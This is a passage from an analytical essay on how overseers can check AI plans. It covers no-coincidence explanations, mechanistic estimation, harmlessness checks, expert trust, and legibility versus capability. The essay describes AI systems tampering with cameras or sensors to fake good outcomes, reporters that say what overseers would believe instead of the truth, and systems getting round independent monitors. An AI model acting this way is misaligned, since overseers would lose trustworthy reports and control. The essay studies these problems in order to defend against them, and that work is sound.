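With n = 10, there are so many possible circuits that some would have the property by chance. As n grows, the chance that any one circuit has the property falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. The centre suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these, and the chance that a random shuffle has the property is about one in 10^455,000, so not even one circuit is likely to have it by chance. If someone finds a large circuit with the property, the reason is almost certainly something about how it works.

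The conjecture is that people could always point this out briefly. More exactly, it says that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with a proposed explanation, and that:

- for every circuit with the property, the program accepts some explanation whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation at all.

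The program can't do this just by trying inputs. It could usually identify a random circuit with n = 10 within a few thousand tries, but would need about 10³⁰ tries for one with n = 100.

These explanations are weaker than proofs. Suppose a circuit with n = 10 leaves the first ten digits alone and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 patterns now matter, and each has one chance in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros, so the chance that none does is about 37 per cent. Some such circuits will have the property for no further reason, so the checking program has to accept "it leaves the first ten digits alone" as an explanation. But it will then accept the same explanation for similar circuits that lack the property. If the hospital director had an explanation like this for the claim that no ward will become dangerous, she would know only that the claim was plausible, not whether it was true.

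Allowing such mistakes makes the conjecture easier to believe. If the program had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Computer scientists have not settled whether this is true, and most doubt it.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property without any short explanation. That would support the length limit, but it wouldn't establish the strong limit. For n = 10, someone could still run all 1,048,576 inputs and confirm that none gives an output ending in ten zeros. For n = 100, there would be about 10⁶⁰ inputs, which is too many for any computer to run but still finite.

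### From circuits to neural networks

The centre cares about circuits because a trained neural network also behaves in a very surprising way, predicting its training data far better than a network with random parameters would. If Gowers's principle holds for networks too, something about the trained network's structure explains its success.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. They needed the networks' outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. Each neuron in a network adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. They found that in very wide networks, the outputs become nearly independent with depth only if that function averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve and does more than multiply by a constant. A common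 function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test. After one layer, two unrelated inputs already have a correlation of about 0.32, and more layers push it towards 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output fixes the problem.

They then state a version of the conjecture for networks with n inputs, each either 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, this property isn't rare. For any one input, the chance that all n outputs are negative is 1 in 2ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one input will make them all negative. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks will have the property, and the checking program can't both accept all of these and reject 99 per cent of networks. A small change would fix this, such as asking only about the first half of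 the outputs. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, has said that the centre would have to abandon the circuit version if its property turned out not to be rare.

Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They write that if the original conjecture is true, it is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpreting AI systems feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

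### Explanations that nobody could read

The explanations the Alignment Research Center wants would not help the hospital director in the way she hopes. According to its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Another program would use it to estimate how the network behaves.

Such estimates could still be valuable. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of disaster is then one in 10¹⁸. Measuring it just by running the system and counting disasters would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could test each separately, in about 3 million runs altogether.

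The centre wants such programs to do at least as well as sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. Its matching sampling principle is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of parameters, that lets a program estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling could in the same time. The program must also be "mechanistic", which the centre has not formally defined but which roughly means that the program may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. Suppose it has tried 100 of about a million possible inputs, the output was 1 each time, and its explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than zero. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic program would estimate about 0.0001, because it has accounted for only 100 inputs.

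*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that did better than sampling for one simple kind of network with random parameters. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the neurons' activity, without running the network on any inputs. For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling.

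The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

This is progress, but random networks are the easy case because they have no learned structure to explain. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. They still conjecture that mechanistic methods can match any other method of estimating any quantity, given the history of how training or some other process selected the network. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another from the rules of chess and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

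Even then, nobody could read off what a network was trying to do. Christiano (2026), in a discussion under *Returning to ARC*, says that an explanation of a chess network would never yield the statement that the network isn't trying to win, though the estimate of its chance of winning would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. Similarly, the hospital director might learn that the chance of a dangerous ward had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 50. That would be a good reason to refuse the plan if she had grounds to trust the program, but she still wouldn't know which ward to look at or why.

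### Where the conjecture stands

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture about circuits. The Alignment Research Center suspects that even if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by incredible luck. The later post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Refuting one of those would therefore count against the original.

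Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, separates two questions that Cheng treats as one, whether an explanation exists and how hard it is to find. He thinks it very likely that every surprising thing a computer program does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network at "less than 50-50". He gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

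One of the centre's researchers acknowledged in 2026 that the centre doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which a network has learned structure. Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models, a set of very small networks, would be a huge milestone. One of them has only 432 parameters. A commenter replied that their own tool had already explained that model, but the code is private.

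Some competence may also have a short explanation that nobody can recover. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that reading it would reveal nothing, in any realistic time, beyond what running it reveals. The original program would still be a short explanation, but nobody could recover it from the scrambled version. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by watching a network throughout its training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. If this proves necessary, a hospital that buys a finished system would need an explanation from the developer, because it could not get one from the system alone.

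One commenter on Christiano's post objects that even a complete account of a network's calculations would not show whether a plan serves people's purposes, because that depends on what they want and what happens to them. This seems right, but an overseer who knows what she wants could still use such an account to find out whether she is likely to get it.

Some of what she needs to know is not in the network. The centre's researcher notes that someone has to count how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships, because nobody can deduce it. Similarly, a perfect account of the hospital system's calculations might show that it closes the ward in March because patients without care at home stay longer in spring. To find out why they have no care in spring, someone would have to ask them.

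## How much an overseer needs explained

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that an overseer may approve a plan only on reasons that she can check. That leaves open what the reasons have to show. The hospital director might want to know that a plan is the best available, that it is good enough, or that it will do no serious harm. If V(p) is the value of a plan p, the three standards are:

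- best: V(p) ≥ V(q) for every other possible plan q
- good enough: V(p) ≥ the least she would accept
- harmless: the chance that p does serious harm ≤ the most she would risk

Someone who wants to show that a plan is good enough or harmless needs to examine only the plan itself, but showing that it is the best requires comparing it with every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of.

There is a good case that an overseer only needs to be able to check in advance that a plan is harmless. If the plan is merely second best, the hospital loses only the extra benefit the best plan would have brought. If the results aren't good enough, the director can drop it. But she can't wait for the results to find out whether it does serious harm. People already treat a lot of expert work this way. A building inspector checks the fire exits and the beams, but doesn't ask the architect to prove that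 no better building was possible.

### A delivery round

Suppose the hospital sends a van to twelve outlying clinics every two days, and the AI system proposes a new route that drives past the nearest clinic and comes back to it last. When the director asks why, the system can tell her only that similar routes have tended to run on time.

A van can visit twelve clinics in 479,001,600 different orders. Mathematicians have shortcuts for comparing them, but traffic and loading times vary, so nobody could easily prove that a given order is the best. An overseer can check whether it is good enough by adding up thirteen driving times from a map or by trying the route for a month.

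To see whether it is harmless, she doesn't need to think about the order at all. She checks that the system can spend only a fixed weekly sum, and that it can set the route but can't order medicines or change the stock records. The driver can go back to the old round within two days. Each clinic has five days' stock after a delivery, and a nurse phones the hospital if the van doesn't come. No clinic will run out as long as

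days until someone notices + days to restore the old round < days of stock

In this case, the inequality is 2 + 2 < 5. The director can check each number by counting boxes and asking the driver, and the inequality holds regardless of how the system chose the route.

The plan to close a surgical ward in March is harder to treat this way. Nurses who leave when the ward closes won't come back within two days, though the director could lend them to other wards and keep the equipment in place. In a hospital, it is also harder to tell a harmful plan from one that isn't good enough, because a patient who waits an extra six months for a new hip is in pain the whole time. So the director would have to check much more than she does for the van, but she still wouldn't have to establish that March is the best month.

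### Harm that nobody can see

The inequality covers only one kind of harm. Suppose the new round keeps vaccines in a warm van for an extra two hours. Spoiled vaccine looks just like good vaccine. The shelves are full, the records are correct, and nobody knows for months that the patients are unprotected. The director could put a thermometer in the van, but she would have to think of it first.

Christiano described a general form of this problem in 2020, which he called "inaccessible information". He defines information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. Everything else is inaccessible. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. They can check what a bank statement shows more easily than how much money they really have. A model may need to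 work out the hidden fact to predict the visible one, and still have no tendency to report it.

Christiano was less worried about scientific theories, which are usually simple, than about something like intuition, where the only defence of a belief is that similar beliefs have done well before. He also imagined a company run entirely on measures it can easily test, which would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. A delivery round could similarly stay within its budget by wearing out the driver. Christiano doubted that debate alone could solve the problem, because he expected that some of this knowledge would never come up in the arguments.

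If the system's belief that a plan is dangerous rests on knowledge nobody can check, then showing that a plan is harmless may be no easier than showing that it is excellent. This is the most serious objection to relaxing premise 4.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the worry into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor inside the AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. The AI searches for sequences that lead to good-looking videos. Some of these protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the prediction is accurate, the predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the tampering, even though the video doesn't.

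Searching makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 10,000 makes the hospital's records look better than the hospital really is. If the system searches a million plans for the one with the best predicted records, about a hundred of them will be misleading in this way, and their inflated records make them more likely to be chosen.

Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the predictor's information into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when a plan is good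 enough to fool people, which is when honesty matters most, so training on easy cases can't distinguish them.

Mistakes in the training data favour a reporter that imitates people over an honest one. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 easy cases, the honest reporter is marked wrong on those 50, while the imitator reproduces the mistakes and is marked right on all 10,000.

The objection shows that people can care about harmlessness without being able to check it. It gives less support to the idea that an overseer must understand the plan. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the reporter honestly answered "no" when asked about the diamond, people could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked. Similarly, the director would understand "the vaccine will be spoiled", but she has no way to make sure that the system will tell her.

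Until someone finds one, the director can rely on checks that don't pass through the system, such as a thermometer it can't access. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might get round them all. They also see something unstable about adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. These are strong reasons for caution about a system that can act on everything the director might measure, but weaker ones for a system that can only choose a van's route.

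### What a novice can judge about an expert

When the director can't check the system's belief that a plan is safe, she is like anyone deciding whether to believe an expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't find out for herself whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, so the novice can seldom check enough of it to accept the conclusion on that basis.

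She can still learn something from how the argument goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because it supports a belief about the subject only by supporting a belief about the expert. He warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign, since a coached witness can give them too. They are even less reliable from a language model, which can write fluently about anything.

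The novice can also ask whether other experts agree, what qualifications the expert has, and whether he has a reason to mislead her. On the last point, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that research funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for research funded by drug companies. An AI system trained to win approval has something like a conflict of interest whenever it describes its own plan.

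Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Suppose adviser X tells the director that a plan is safe, and adviser Y agrees. The strength of their combined evidence is

[P(X says safe | safe) ÷ P(X says safe | unsafe)] × [P(Y agrees | X says safe, safe) ÷ P(Y agrees | X says safe, unsafe)]

If X calls 90 per cent of safe plans safe, and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, its approval is three times as likely for a safe plan as for an unsafe one. If Y is equally good and judges independently, approval from both is nine times as likely for a safe plan. But if Y simply repeats X's answer, the ratio stays at three, and the director learns nothing from asking Y. Ten copies of one AI system therefore provide no more evidence than one if they always give the same answer, and different systems trained on the same records may add little.

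Goldman thinks an expert's past results may be the best evidence. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street that day will be able to see. Novices can often check a statement later that they couldn't check when the expert made it, so they can count how often the expert was right. Judging the system by its record instead of its reasons suits the van's punctuality and the weekly rotas, where the system gets the regular, quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

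Judging a system by its results works badly when disasters are rare. A system that causes a disaster with one plan in 200 has about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 plans without one. The director would see a perfect record and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system was safe. Results also don't always become clear to everyone. If nobody tests the vaccine, people may never find out whether it works.

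Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed, and even that may overstate how well novices can judge experts, since it can take some expertise to tell a good qualification from an empty one. But he shows that novices can have good reasons to trust an expert whose reasoning they don't understand.

### A feeling that something is wrong

*Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) measured one kind of unexplained judgement about harm. The study covered 3,890 children who had seen a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders with a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, doctors recorded whether the child seemed seriously ill from the history and examination. They also recorded any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

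The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling, or were unsure whether they had, about two of the six and about 44 of the other 3,363. The likelihood ratio compares those two rates:

(2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363) ≈ 25.5

A child in this group had about one chance in 560 of being seriously ill. If the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong, the chance rose to one in 23. Without one, it fell only to about one in 830. The feeling was therefore a useful warning, but its absence was little reassurance, and doctors did not have it for four of the six seriously ill children.

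With only six cases, the ratio is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 82). Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, which may have affected who went into hospital.

Van den Bruel and colleagues then looked for what had triggered the feeling. The strongest contextual factor was a parent saying that this illness was different from any the child had had before. Drowsiness, unusual breathing, weight loss and convulsions also contributed. Together, the features they found accounted for only about a third of the variation in the feeling. Experienced doctors reported it less often, perhaps because they had learned to notice the same signs consciously and had already included them in their assessment.

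Later studies give less support to gut feeling. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, gut feeling was no longer associated with a return visit to the doctor. The feeling may have contained little beyond the symptoms on the researchers' list, in which case people could have stated most of it. But the doctors also prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals when they had the feeling, which may have prevented some return visits. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that a doctor's feeling that a child was seriously ill was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when the doctor was still training in paediatrics. A doctor's sense of reassurance did help to predict that a child had no such infection.

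An unexplained alarm can therefore be informative, though how much seems to depend on who has it and where. Van den Bruel and colleagues want a doctor who has such a feeling about a child to examine the child fully, get advice from someone more experienced, and tell the parents clearly what to watch for. They don't suggest treating the child because of the feeling alone.

Van den Bruel and Thompson also describe a rule that uses the doctor's gut feeling. The doctor can largely rule out a serious infection if they have no gut feeling and the child has no shortness of breath, no temperature above 39.5°C and, if aged 12 to 30 months, no diarrhoea. The rule catches 97 per cent of serious infections and wrongly flags 13 per cent of children without one. Anyone can check whether a doctor followed the rule, even though the feeling itself can't be checked.

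The director could use her system's forecasts in a similar way. If it predicts trouble on a ward but can't explain why, she can send someone to look, and a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. But she shouldn't cancel the inspection because of an unexplained prediction that all will be well. This works only if the system reports the trouble it foresees, because a reporter that imitates her would raise only the alarms she would have raised herself.

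### The price of answers people can follow

An overseer who still wants reasons may have to accept worse answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using primary-school mathematics problems. They first trained a model with rewards only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes and took longer.

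The researchers then trained the model together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept half the time, and wrong solutions that would fool it the other half. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better and faster at judging the solutions meant to be correct. The experiment tests justification, since Kirchner and colleagues ignore how the model actually reached its answer.

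The model trained this way was less accurate than the one trained only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. The training worked with a verifier a thousandth the size of the larger model, but with one ten times smaller still, it became unstable and produced weak, unclear solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, which would be a problem for anyone overseeing a system far more capable than they are.

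They also suggested avoiding the tax by separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is right. Kim and Lee tried something like this. They trained one model to solve the problems, without regard for clarity, and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A model they trained by a method similar to the 2024 one got only 22.3 per cent right.

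The tax nearly disappeared on these problems. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and they note that the older method may have done badly partly because its model couldn't reason before writing its proof. Also, every right answer in primary-school mathematics has a short justification. If a model plans to close a ward in March and has only a forecast to go on, there are no reasons for a second model to translate.

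Studies of reasoning models find that making them easier to monitor involves some loss of ability or efficiency, though the size of the loss is uncertain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing time. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

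In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. Across about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the more accurate models tended to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found a weak relationship, which was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. In one case, training that made a small model much easier to monitor considerably reduced its performance.

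### Whether anyone will pay it

Some developers accept such a tradeoff in principle. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might have to accept one to deploy its models safely. It also aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and has promised to publish how easily new reasoning models can be monitored, for as long as it relies on that monitoring for safety. Farquhar and his colleagues would accept a similar loss from MONA for strongly superhuman systems.

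Others expect competition to favor AI systems that people can't understand. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, warn that training models to reason legibly may make them less capable, which could limit how many developers do it. They add that many people expect unreadable reasoning to prevail eventually, because ordinary language is unlikely to be the most efficient way for a machine to reason. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2021, writing that if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results works very well, someone may deploy such a system despite the risks.

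The evidence doesn't show that requiring explanations must make a system much less effective, but even a small disadvantage can matter a great deal between close rivals. The disadvantage is less of a problem if overseers ask only for evidence that a plan is harmless. A delivery company that lets its system choose only routes it can explain will deliver more slowly than a rival without that rule. If the company instead requires five days' stock of medicine at every clinic, it can use the fastest routes the system finds, and pays for some extra shelves and a few boxes that go out of date. A rival could still save that money by not requiring the stock, and might go years without a problem, so a hospital would probably have to write the requirement into its contracts.
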